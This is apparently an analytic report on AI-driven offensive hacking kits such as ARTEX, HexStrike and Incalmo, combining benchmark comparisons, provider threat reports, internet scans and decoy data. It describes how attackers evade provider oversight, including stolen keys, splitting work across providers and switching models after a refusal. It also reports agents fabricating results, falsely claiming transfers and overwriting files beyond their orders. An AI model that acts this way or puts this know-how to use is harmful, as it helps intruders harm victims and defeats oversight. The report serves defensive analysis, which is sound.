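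Nine models used dos Santos's harness. Three of them, all versions of Claude Opus, also did the task without it, using a command line and the same security programs. He reports the median of each set of runs.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack categories covered, with harness | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack categories covered, without | 21% | 39% | 54% |
| Stages of long attacks completed, with harness | 92% | 97% | 100% |
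| Stages of long attacks completed, without | 9% | 14% | 25% |
| Reported findings that were correct, with harness | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Reported findings that were correct, without | 53% | 61% | 72% |

With the harness, Opus 4.8 took over all three sections of the network in 134 minutes, and the run cost $112. Without it, the model needed more than 400 minutes, and a run cost more, $149, because the model wasted so many steps. The unaided model also invented output from commands it hadn't run and mistook error messages for signs of success. The harness accepted a finding only with the raw output to prove it.

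There are good reasons to distrust the size of these gaps. The unaided models received a description of the network, a login and a three-sentence prompt. The harness came with 22 sets of expert instructions and seven plans for longer attacks, covering the same categories on which dos Santos scored the models. One of the 14 categories was checking for ways an intruder could keep access, which the short prompt didn't include. The harness also used a different model to check each finding, so the comparison doesn't strictly hold the model fixed. That second model may account for some of the better accuracy.

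The paper also contains careless mistakes, giving three unaided runs per model in one passage and nine in another, and crediting Incalmo to the wrong people. The harness probably does help a lot, since all three models did better with it, which agrees with Singer and colleagues' result. But a better-written prompt might have closed a fair part of the gap, and no one has independently checked the figures.

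If the scores for the other six models are roughly right, they matter more for capability control. With the harness, GLM 5.3 covered 100% of the categories at $80 a run, and Kimi K3 covered 96% at $75. Both are open-weight, and open-weight models had made no progress in the Incalmo study. So within about a year, kits had begun to help some models whose providers can't cut off access.

### Two scores on the same day

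A comparison outside security avoids the problem of a kit that contains the answers to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive tasks, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter let Astra use context-management features that OpenAI designed. Context management means deciding which parts of a growing record the model keeps in view and how to shorten or store the rest. Incalmo's record-keeping services do something similar. Here, context management made a great difference to one of the strongest models available.

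ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score, which makes sense for comparing companies' models. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what a person could do with Astra, since people who want results will use the harness that works best.

### Undefended networks and published answers

Nobody was defending any of the practice targets. Singer et al. and dos Santos both acknowledge this, but it is hard to tell which way the lack of defenders biases the comparison.

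A kit might help an attacker more when the target has defenders. In the Windows experiment, the unaided Opus 4.8 made four rounds of password guesses that would have locked accounts in a real company and might well have alerted someone. The harness first checked the limit on wrong guesses and stayed below it. But a kit might also help less, because its conventional programs do the same thing each time, and defenders who have studied a public kit can learn to recognise it. An agent that writes fresh commands for every job has no such fixed pattern. Settling this would take an experiment with working defences, and even that would not establish how well a kit works in real intrusions.

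Published solutions that leak into a model's training data also tend to make a kit look less valuable than it is, because a model that remembers a solution has less need of tools. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 usable write-ups of puzzle solutions from 543 competitions. They excluded the competitions that their tests drew on, but a company that trains a model on much of the web may not have left them out. Zhuo and colleagues also found that 6% of the puzzles in existing benchmarks were faulty, and an unsolvable puzzle can't show any difference between harnesses.

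Singer and colleagues argue that the earlier systems' failure on their networks suggests the models hadn't seen anything similar in training. That is plausible for 2025, but they have since published the networks, so it may not hold for models trained later.

### Models that write their own tools

If models keep improving, they may be able to do the work that kits now do for them. Anthropic compared two of its models on the simulated Equifax network. With a command line and standard tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped before finding the target. With Incalmo, the same model took the data from all 48 databases. The later Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Sonnet 4.5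 recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote the code to exploit it without looking anything up.

This is the clearest case of a model replacing a supplied tool, but it is limited. Anthropic says that without the specialised kit, Sonnet 4.5 still couldn't make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks it tried. The flaw dated from 2017 and is very well documented. Sonnet 4.5 was also a smaller advance than the comparison with Sonnet 3.5 suggests, because in the Incalmo study Sonnet 4 had already taken data from one database on an Equifax network with only a command line.

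Sonnet 4.5 still used the standard penetration-testing programs, which anyone can download, but it no longer needed the layer that Singer and colleagues had built on top of them. This is a problem for efforts to control kits, because that layer is the only part scarce enough to control.

Later models seem to need even less help developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview can turn flaws into working components and combine them into complete attacks. Cheaper models are also improving, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. The security company Forescout tested 50 models and found that half could produce working exploits on their own in 2026, whereas 93% had failed a year earlier. Forescout sells security products, and some of the rise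 could come from a change in which models it tested. Even so, an exploit library is probably becoming less useful to anyone with a strong model.

Getting through a whole network takes more than exploits. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, observed Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. CyberScoop reported in May 2026 that a newer version completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten, though with so few attempts the difference could be chance. The networks were small and undefended. The scores indicate how capable the agents have become, but not whether a specialised kit would still have helped, because the tests didn't compare the same model with and without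 one.

The Windows experiment allows that comparison across three successive models, though its figures may be unreliable. The harness's advantage in attack categories covered fell from 75 percentage points with Opus 4.6 to 61 with Opus 4.7 and 46 with Opus 4.8. This drop was inevitable because the harness was already at or near 100% and the unaided models were improving. On the stages of long attacks, where the unaided models had much more room to improve, the advantage was 83 points with the first two models and 75 with the third. Newer models were therefore catching up on techniques they could try one at a time, but only slowly on attacks that required many techniques in order.

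On this evidence, models are replacing exploit code first, while the parts of a kit that handle planning and record-keeping are lasting longer. The two Astra scores suggest that even a very strong model gains from better record-keeping. No model can generate other parts, such as logins and the money to pay for its own runs, though an agent may be able to steal them.

A model could also build the harness it lacks. In one method that Wei and colleagues tested, the model proposed a new workflow for its own harness, got the workflow's results on practice puzzles, and then proposed another. But the puzzles were easy, and the model was a modest open-weight one that predated 2025's stronger releases. A more informative experiment would give a current model a command line and a day to prepare, then compare it with the same model using the best public kit. If the two did equally well, withdrawing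 the kit would delay an attacker by about a day.

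## Providers' records: how attackers build their own tool kits

Attackers are already running an informal version of that experiment. They give a general-purpose agent a command line and have it help build the parts it lacks. Some of them used models hosted by Anthropic or Google, and both companies published accounts of these attempts in 2026.

### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider has each account's registration and payment details, as well as the text that the harness sends at each step. If an attacker connects a scanner, the provider can read the scanner's description before the agent uses it. The provider can also follow an attacker building a kit, as the attacker asks for a program, comes back with an error message and asks for a repair.

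A provider can see only what happens on its own service. If the attacker runs the finished program himself, the provider has only the code. If he moves to an open-weight model on his own computer, the provider has no record of what he does there. He can also split the work between companies. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a China-linked espionage group that used one program to switch among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so each company could see at most its own part.

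One account doesn't always mean one person, either. In May, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a periodic report by Google's threat intelligence team, described a China-linked group that pooled accounts from several providers behind a relay. Anyone using a stolen key appears under its owner's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that his requests mixed with those of the paying customers.

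Providers find it even harder to establish what happened at the target. In an intrusion, the provider can read what the victim's systems sent back to the agent, but it also reads the agent's own claims of success, which may be false. In influence operations, which try to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind them, Anthropic says it can no longer see the operation once it goes live. After that it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms.

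Google also learns about attacks from its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins from inside the victims' networks, and from researchers who examine servers that attackers have left open to the internet. In May, Google described a criminal group's script that used a previously unreported flaw to get past two-factor login on a popular administration program. Google Threat Intelligence Group didn't believe that Gemini, Google's own model, had been involved, but had high confidence that some model had, partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on attackers leaving such signs in their code.

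### The 832 banned accounts

The largest public count is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the original report behind the Anthropic study mentioned earlier. The researchers chose the 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, because these had enough detail to work with. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries, and matched these to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

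Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used the model to write malware, 64.7% used it to hide malicious code, and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). Fewer than 12 used it to operate the remote-login services that intruders commonly use to move around. Attackers therefore wanted help mostly before the break-in.

The 67.3% is the share of accounts that made parts, not kits. The malware category covers custom scripts and programs for managing accounts automatically, as well as what most people would call malware. ATT&CK has no label for a harness, so the researchers couldn't count harnesses.

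They found that 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a finished harness with command-line access, so most of these people didn't need to build one. These users started roughly where the weaker agents in the controlled experiments did, with a capable general agent and whatever programs they chose to install.

The 6.5% figure also fits those experiments, in which models with only a command line rarely got through a whole network in 2025. But there are more ordinary explanations. Many attackers may never have got into a network, or they may have used older tools once inside.

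The percentages may not apply to attackers who weren't banned, because Anthropic may catch some kinds of attackers more often than others. Suppose it is twice as likely to catch, and describe in enough detail, an account that uses Claude for lateral movement as one that doesn't. The true share of such accounts among attackers on its service would then be about 3.4%, not 6.5%. If it is half as likely, the true share would be about 12%. In either case, preparation would still be much more common than lateral movement.

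The evidence for a trend over time is weaker. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could account for the whole rise. The odds that an account in the sample was at medium risk or above rose by a factor of about 2.5, so an improvement of that size in how well Anthropic caught riskier accounts relative to the rest would produce the same rise without any change in attackers' behaviour. That would be a large improvement for six months, and attackers' techniques also shifted somewhat towards work inside networks, so some of the rise is probably real.

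They also report that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, but this finding is partly circular because lateral movement is among the activities weighted most heavily in their scoring.

Older signs of a dangerous attacker, such as the number of techniques used, turned out to be nearly useless. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues expect the harness and tools that attackers build around the model to become the better sign, but they support this prediction mainly with a single case.

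### GTG-1002

That case is a spying campaign, labelled GTG-1002, that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers ran Claude Code on a free operating system that comes with penetration-testing programs. Guru and colleagues report that the attackers connected open-source security tools to Claude Code through MCP.

The attackers themselves built the layer that joined the stages of an attack together, from the first survey of a target to the theft of data. Singer and colleagues found a similar layer decisive in their experiments. A list of the techniques an attacker used doesn't reveal this layer. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several accounts that scored as low risk used more.

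In its first account, Anthropic put the agent's share of the work at 80% to 90%, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, but didn't explain how it calculated that share. If an agent runs 900 scans and lookups while a person makes 100 decisions about targets and stolen data, the agent has done 90% of the steps, but few people would say it supplied 90% of the judgment. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

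The agent also overstated its findings, claimed to have logins that didn't work, and presented public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because somebody had to check the results. Dos Santos saw the same problem mainly in agents without his harness, so a better-built kit would presumably have reduced it.

Security researchers criticised the report for lacking evidence. It didn't include indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could use to search their own records for the same attacker. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the agent's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's 2026 study adds detail about the kit and the techniques, but no outsider seems to have confirmed the agent's share of the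 work. The basic design is much easier to believe, because it needs nothing unusual and other attackers have since used similar designs.

### Trying out public kits

Google's trackers record that spread through 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on the last quarter of 2025, when state-linked groups were mostly experimenting. APT31, a Chinese group, tried out HexStrike, a public kit that connects models to security tools through MCP, and had Gemini analyse the results of tests against targets in the United States. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini to build a code-auditing tool with AI built in. A third, probably APT41, gave Gemini the documentation of open-source tools and asked it to explain what they were for. Google had found an advertisement for a tool that supposedly ran autonomous agents, but no evidence that attackers were using such capabilities on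 real targets.

By May that had changed. A suspected China-linked attacker had used HexStrike and Strix, another public kit, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the attacker added an existing memory product to HexStrike. It recorded the agent's findings about the target so that the agent could still use them after switching tools. This kind of record-keeping had made a large difference in the experiments.

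Other attackers experimented with a public skill that contains a digest of more than 85,000 software flaws, which security researchers reported to a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016. The skill gives the model examples of how experienced people find mistakes, and Google's analysts think it can steer the model towards logic errors it would otherwise miss. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without the skill, so how much it helps is unknown.

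### Kits that attackers built around Claude

Anthropic's September report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives the fullest description of what attackers now build. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had skills for most stages of its operations, from registering domains to sending phishing emails. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The people involved mainly edited the skills when a workflow needed refining.

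A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, built a research programme to find flaws in network equipment and security products. Its agents read through a product's code using a standard analysis program, proposed possible flaws, wrote attacks and tested them on copies in a laboratory. Notes and target lists carried over from one session to the next. In a month, one workflow produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" new flaws. The number that worked may be smaller, though Anthropic says the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product.

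Two other attackers, the French-speaking activist and a Russian-speaking criminal labelled GTG-50020, used public kits such as PentAGI. The criminal had one kit test web applications on live systems and exploit whatever it found, without supervision. In a separate workflow of his own, he listed the targets and agents divided the work.

The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian group had state backing, and one of the Chinese operators was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The activist is a better example, because he apparently worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Even in his case, the provider's records of what the model did for him don't show what he could have done without it.

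Anthropic cautions that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them, and that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. A more autonomous kit mainly lets an attacker go after more targets with the same effort.

### September: none. November: one

In its September tracker, Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" on real targets, but it had seen two more China-linked groups working toward them. One used Gemini to design a penetration-testing kit that would observe a target, reason about it and act. Google saw only attempts to build the kit and disabled the group's assets. The other was the group that switched among three companies' models. Help Net Security reports that this group combined the models with a standard program for testing websites, a public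 penetration-testing kit and existing malware for stealing logins.

The same tracker described "Recon", a kit that Google found on an exposed server along with its agents' written instructions and memory files. Soon afterwards the server was running a dashboard for checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Some of the keys were for AI services, so this kit could supply other kits with credentials and computing budget. Google also described an agent that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours after an attacker gave it a prompt and instructions. Google evidently didn't count that as fully autonomous, which suggests it defines the term strictly.

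Two months later, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes exploit_agent, a kit with several agents that Google found on another exposed server. The kit was connected to both hosted and local models. When the maker of a popular web application announced a security fix, the kit compared the old and new code to find the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it.

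The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in, so the operator was an attacker, not a researcher. But a comment in a configuration file described the work as a pilot. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and didn't establish that the stolen data came from the kit's attacks. Such attacks may also fail often. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of broken attack programs for those flaws appeared online, part of what Google describes as a flood of faulty exploits written by models.

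The change between September and November may also be smaller than it looks. Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, reports a narrower version of Google's September statement, that there was no fully autonomous exploitation of previously unknown flaws. exploit_agent doesn't meet that standard either, because it attacks flaws that the software's maker has already found and fixed. This is easier because an agent looking for a known flaw has much less to read, mainly the code before and after the fix and the maker's notes on what changed, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

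"First" here also means the first that Google saw. Anthropic's September report had already described GTG-50020's agents testing and exploiting live systems without supervision. The two companies may have observed different attackers, or they may define the end of human involvement differently. Either way, Google's finding is weak evidence that autonomous attacks began in November. It is stronger evidence that at least one attacker had put together the whole sequence, using some models that no provider could switch off.

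Attackers were adapting public kits at the same time. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that from late August to early October, Google tracked someone using a customised version of PentAGI to survey organisations in Asia and scan them for flaws. Google also found evidence that a China-linked group was building its own attack kit, probably for espionage. It judges that current kits are fast but leave behind traffic and code that make them easier to detect.

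### Kits for influence operations

People who run influence operations build kits in much the same way. In August 2026 Google investigated a platform meant to automate whole campaigns on political topics in Europe and the Middle East. Separately, a contractor was building a system to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. Models would imitate ordinary browsing on each account for a while before it began posting. Help Net Security reports that he planned to sell the system to his own government and foreign clients.

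Anthropic found operators who kept their political line, lists of banned words and approved sources in files that they reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. These files work like skills, and with them different people could produce matching material without knowing one another. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method.

The kits haven't brought propagandists much of an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic saw little sign that real people read them. The operations that reached many people did so through state-controlled radio and television. Of the components listed earlier, a propagandist can now get the model, the harness and the instructions fairly cheaply, but he still needs access to an audience before his articles are useful, whereas an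 attacker can immediately use a scan that finds an open server. Anthropic may be understating the reach of these propaganda operations, since it often stops them early and can't follow them closely afterwards.

### Taken parts and home-made parts

Attackers rarely built a whole kit from scratch. The table shows, for six cases, which parts they took from elsewhere and which they made, usually with a model's help.

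| Case | Parts taken | Parts made |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code, open-source security tools | Layer that joins the stages of an attack |
| Suspected China-linked attacker (Google, May) | HexStrike, Strix, a memory system | None reported |
| China-linked group with three companies' models (Google, September) | Models, website tester, public penetration-testing kit, malware | Attack scripts, phishing messages |
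| Russian espionage group (Anthropic) | Claude Code, a messaging library | Skills, malware, phishing platform |
| GTG-10007 (Anthropic) | Claude, code-analysis program, search engine for exposed machines | Skills, collection of notes on flaws, campaign records |
| GTG-50020 (Anthropic) | Public penetration-testing kit, stolen keys | Target files, workflow for dividing the work |

Apart from malware and attack scripts, the parts attackers make themselves are mostly instructions, notes and connecting code, which take little effort to write. They get the parts that would be expensive to make, above all the model, from elsewhere.

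It is hard for a provider to stop someone from building a kit, because requests such as connecting a scanner to an agent or saving notes between sessions are ordinary work for a programmer. The purpose becomes clear when the parts run together against a target, and by then the attacker may have moved them to another service.

### Careless users, company interests and no denominator

These records overrepresent attackers who were easy to find. Anthropic describes only attackers whose accounts it identified. Google discovered Recon and exploit_agent because their operators had left servers open, which a careful intelligence service would be less likely to do. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine and secures his server would not appear in either company's reports unless a victim called in investigators. Anthropic also says it picked its September cases because they were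 the most notable and novel. They show what some attackers can build, but the typical case is likely to be cruder.

Both companies have something to gain from these reports. Google sells security services, and accounts of dangerous attackers help to sell them. Anthropic benefits from the impression that its models are powerful and that it watches them closely. It wrote in its September report that only one of the misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That may well be true, but only Anthropic can check it. But both companies also make the unflattering admission that spies and criminals used their products. Anthropic also published the attackers' network addresses and domains for several of the September cases, so other defenders can test at least some of its claims.

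Anthropic's and Google's reports don't give enough information to calculate what share of attackers build kits, or what share of break-ins involve one. Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts it examined or how many it banned for cyber misuse in total, and Google gives examples without any count. Mandiant, which sees break-ins whether or not the attacker used AI, wrote in March 2026 that it didn't consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times.

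Anthropic could narrow the gap without exposing any customer by publishing how many accounts it has banned for cyber misuse and what share of them had agents connected to security tools. It may already have most of this data, since the text it receives includes the tool descriptions.

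## Internet scans and decoy systems: how widely public tool kits are run

An internet scan finds servers running a particular kit, whatever model the kit calls. It can therefore detect kits connected to open-weight models, which providers' records miss.

Most published scans cover a few agentic offensive frameworks that anyone could download. HexStrike AI, one of the kits in Google's reports, came out in 2025. CyberStrikeAI followed on the code-sharing site GitHub late that year and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, gained more than 7,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. PentAGI appeared in several of the providers' cases. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Google's incident responders also found attackers using CAIRN, alongside HexStrike and ARTEX. ARTEX is the newest of the five and by far the most common in the scans.

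### How ARTEX works

A Chinese engineer posted ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. The engineer, who used the name Autumn-27, intended it for authorised tests and withdrew the code in October after attackers began using it, but copies still circulate. The same developer maintains ScopeSentry, which lists an organisation's internet-facing machines and scans them for flaws. The internet-scanning company Censys describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that kind of scanning, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

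ARTEX has no model of its own. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi.

The operator names a target and a goal. A model breaks the goal into objectives that the system can verify, and a planner agent turns these into an ordered list of tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security programs and write the results to a shared record. One part of the record maps the target's domains, servers and services, and the other lists the goals, steps taken and flaws found. After each new entry, the planner decides what to do next. A reporter agent writes up the findings for the operator.

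Like Incalmo, ARTEX keeps its record outside the model's accumulated text. Its planner also reconsiders after every result, which avoids one fault of the planner that David and Gervais tested, which acted only on its first guess. Both features should help, but only a controlled comparison could measure how much.

The operator can write rules to keep the agents within an agreed scope. Shivam reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, warned that the software doesn't technically enforce these rules. Whether the agents follow them depends on the configuration and the model, so even a lawful tester's agents might stray onto somebody else's systems.

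### How a scan finds a console

*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that continually collects data on the internet's hosts and services. In outline, a scanner tries to connect to one internet address after another and stores the responses. ARTEX's operators control it through a web page called the console. If an operator leaves the console open to the internet, the scanner receives the page just as a visitor would. Researchers who have studied a copy of the software can then search the stored responses for the page's distinctive features.

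An internet scan finds only consoles that respond to it. ARTEX works equally well behind a firewall or on a private network, where an outside scan can't reach it. Modified copies are also harder to find, because researchers may not know what to look for until they have seen one. The security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants by 24 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that some users of one fork, AntiFox, stole cloud logins with it.

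Exposed consoles are common across AI software. In July 2026, Censys found 267,915 addresses exposing 44 kinds of AI-related software, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The number of exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, rose from two in January to 85,478 three months later. The ARTEX counts are far smaller, but even a few people using an attack kit can do a lot of damage.

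### Three counts in November

| Scanner | When | Scope | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 4 November | Hosts exposing an ARTEX console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Systems that hosted ARTEX then or earlier | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | ARTEX consoles live and public at the time | 1,608 |
| Shadowserver | 23 November | Servers running any identified framework | Over 4,200 |

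*Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security company Check Point, gives two figures for ARTEX systems, the larger of which includes 949 that were no longer publicly available. Some of their operators may have stopped using ARTEX, while others may have moved it to a new address or put it behind a firewall. An operator who changed servers twice could be counted three times in the larger figure, so the smaller one, 1,608, is the number to compare with Censys's.

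The two companies found different sets of servers, though their totals are only 10% apart. Censys placed 726 hosts in the United States, 387 in Hong Kong and 177 in China. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) gives Check Point's counts as 882, 295 and 103. Check Point therefore found at least 156 American servers that Censys didn't, and Censys found at least 166 in Hong Kong and China that Check Point didn't. Together they found at least 1,774 public consoles, taking the larger count for each place and for the rest of the world. These minimums assume that the companies scanned at about the same time and agree on where each server is, which they may not. A server's location is also weak evidence of where its operator is, since anyone can rent a server abroad.

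The FBI's alert of 13 November mentions more than 1,600 exposed consoles. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes that number to outside researchers, so the alert doesn't add a fourth count.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, counted several frameworks together. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 87% of the servers it found ran ARTEX and 6% ran CyberStrikeAI, which works out at about 3,650 and 250 servers. The ARTEX figure is more than double either company's count from early November. Some of the increase is probably real, since Infrawatch also saw ARTEX servers multiply in early November. But Shadowserver's total had been under 3,700 a day earlier, and at that rate the number of servers would double in less than six days. More likely, Shadowserver had learned to recognise another variant, or someone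 had switched on a large batch of servers.

About 650 of the 1,465 hosts Censys counted were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which leaves about 815 that look distinct. If a single customer was behind each block, two customers account for 44% of the count. Several people can also share one console, so the number of operators can't be worked out from the scans. The scans are still reasonable evidence that ARTEX had spread to hundreds of separate deployments within about three months of its release.

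### Attackers or testers

A scan also can't show whether the operator has permission to attack anything. TechRadar's report on the Censys scan opens by describing about 1,500 "malicious instances" but later repeats Censys's warning that some aren't malicious. According to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, Silas Cutler, who did the research for Censys, said authorised testers might be running some of them. He couldn't explain why so many were exposed online, since ARTEX doesn't need to be.

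Other software on the same server gives some evidence of the operator's purpose. Censys found that 155 of the ARTEX hosts, or 10.6%, also ran at least one other program it classes as a threat. These included software for controlling machines after a break-in, such as Cobalt Strike and Vshell. But Cobalt Strike started out as a commercial product for testers, and Censys's list also includes ScopeSentry, which a lawful tester might well use alongside ARTEX. Seventy hosts ran both CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, so some operators were apparently trying more than one framework, which either an attacker or a lawful tester might do.

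The 10.6% could overstate or understate the share of attackers, because some of the 155 may be testers and some of the remaining 1,310 may be attackers who keep their other programs elsewhere. Open file directories are more informative. Censys found 32 hosts where anyone could browse the operator's files, which in some cases included malware and tools for moving around inside a Windows network. Even these hosts could belong to testers imitating attackers, and the only way to be sure is to read what the operator asked the agents to do.

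### Ten open databases

Check Point was able to do this for ten ARTEX systems because their operators had misconfigured them and exposed the full databases. The records included the operators' instructions, the agents' steps and the models they used. The table gives the results of three campaigns.

| Targets | Duration | What the agents reported or obtained | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten iPhone app-signing services | 14–29 October | Over 300 signing certificates with passwords | 3 certificates |
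| 13 sites trading in game accounts | About 5 days | Over 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000 (estimate) |
| 292 cryptocurrency and payment targets | 4 days | 230 security findings | No money |

A signing certificate lets its holder distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, and this operator apparently wanted certificates to resell. He ran two consoles side by side for two weeks and mostly asked questions such as "What's the progress?" IT-Online reports that the agents found the certificate databases by themselves, then checked the certificates' passwords, private keys and expiry dates and whether Apple had revoked them, and that only three certificates passed every check.

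The models processed about 36 billion tokens in that campaign, and Check Point estimated the cost at $700 to $1,500, based on DeepSeek's official prices. The rate, two to four cents per million tokens, is probably this low because most of the tokens were earlier text that the models reread, which is billed at a discount. Each usable certificate cost the operator roughly $230 to $500 in model fees. The game-account campaign cost less, at $180 to $360, according to Antipov (2026), in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*.

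That operator's agents found sensitive data in ordinary files that some of the sites had left open to the internet. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that about 3.3% of a sample of the stolen records still gave access to an account. Applying that rate to the whole collection gives the estimate of 6,000 working accounts and implies a model cost of three to six cents for each. That cost fits the theoretical case of a criminal who can tolerate frequent failure. It excludes servers and the operator's time, which was evidently short.

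The cryptocurrency campaign failed. Its agents exchanged 400,791 messages, about 70 a minute, but the operator's wallet had a balance of zero and no transactions. Several agents had told him that they had transferred money to him. They had sent requests to payment systems and received replies containing the word "success".

Dos Santos's harness reduced false claims by requiring the raw output behind each finding, but that rule alone wouldn't have helped here because the output was genuine. The agents had misunderstood it and needed to check the wallet. The certificate thief's agents did better because they tested for what he wanted, a working certificate.

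IT-Online says that nobody prompted the cryptocurrency agents again after setting the initial goals, but according to Spider's Web, the operator saw that no money was coming in and then allowed the system to look for new victims. If so, he changed the plan at least once, though that is still very little direction for four days of attacks.

The same agents also overwrote a file on a service that distributes iPhone apps, which the operator hadn't specifically asked them to do. They were looking for a way into a particular cryptocurrency wallet when they found exposed cloud credentials that let them alter the service's files. After overwriting the file, they confirmed that the change had worked. The owners later restored the original, and Check Point found no sign that the operator had profited.

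The agents got in mostly through weak passwords, missing access checks and data left in public files, but they also exploited some more serious flaws. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the ten databases. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused some requests, its operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model. Ten careless operators can't represent all ARTEX users, and skilled operators probably choose harder targets and secure their databases. Check Point also sells protection against attacks like these. But the databases record what the operators typed, so they are better evidence of how much people direct these kits than a provider's estimate of an agent's share of the work.

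### Agents that sent their records to a decoy

Amazon's cloud business got a similar view from MadPot, its network of decoy systems that imitate the software attackers commonly look for. Amazon said in 2023 that MadPot had tens of thousands of sensors. Some now imitate services for accessing language models.

Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent requests to these fake model services. The requests contained records of the agents' own campaigns because a harness sends its accumulated text to the model service at every step. The attackers had presumably mistaken the decoys for unprotected services they could use at someone else's expense.

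The largest campaign in the records was a hunt for keys to AI models. The agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted the keys stored in them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the pool then paid for the models the agents used to find more keys. The operators had told the agents to search certain countries in a set order, prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and skip mainland China and government domains.

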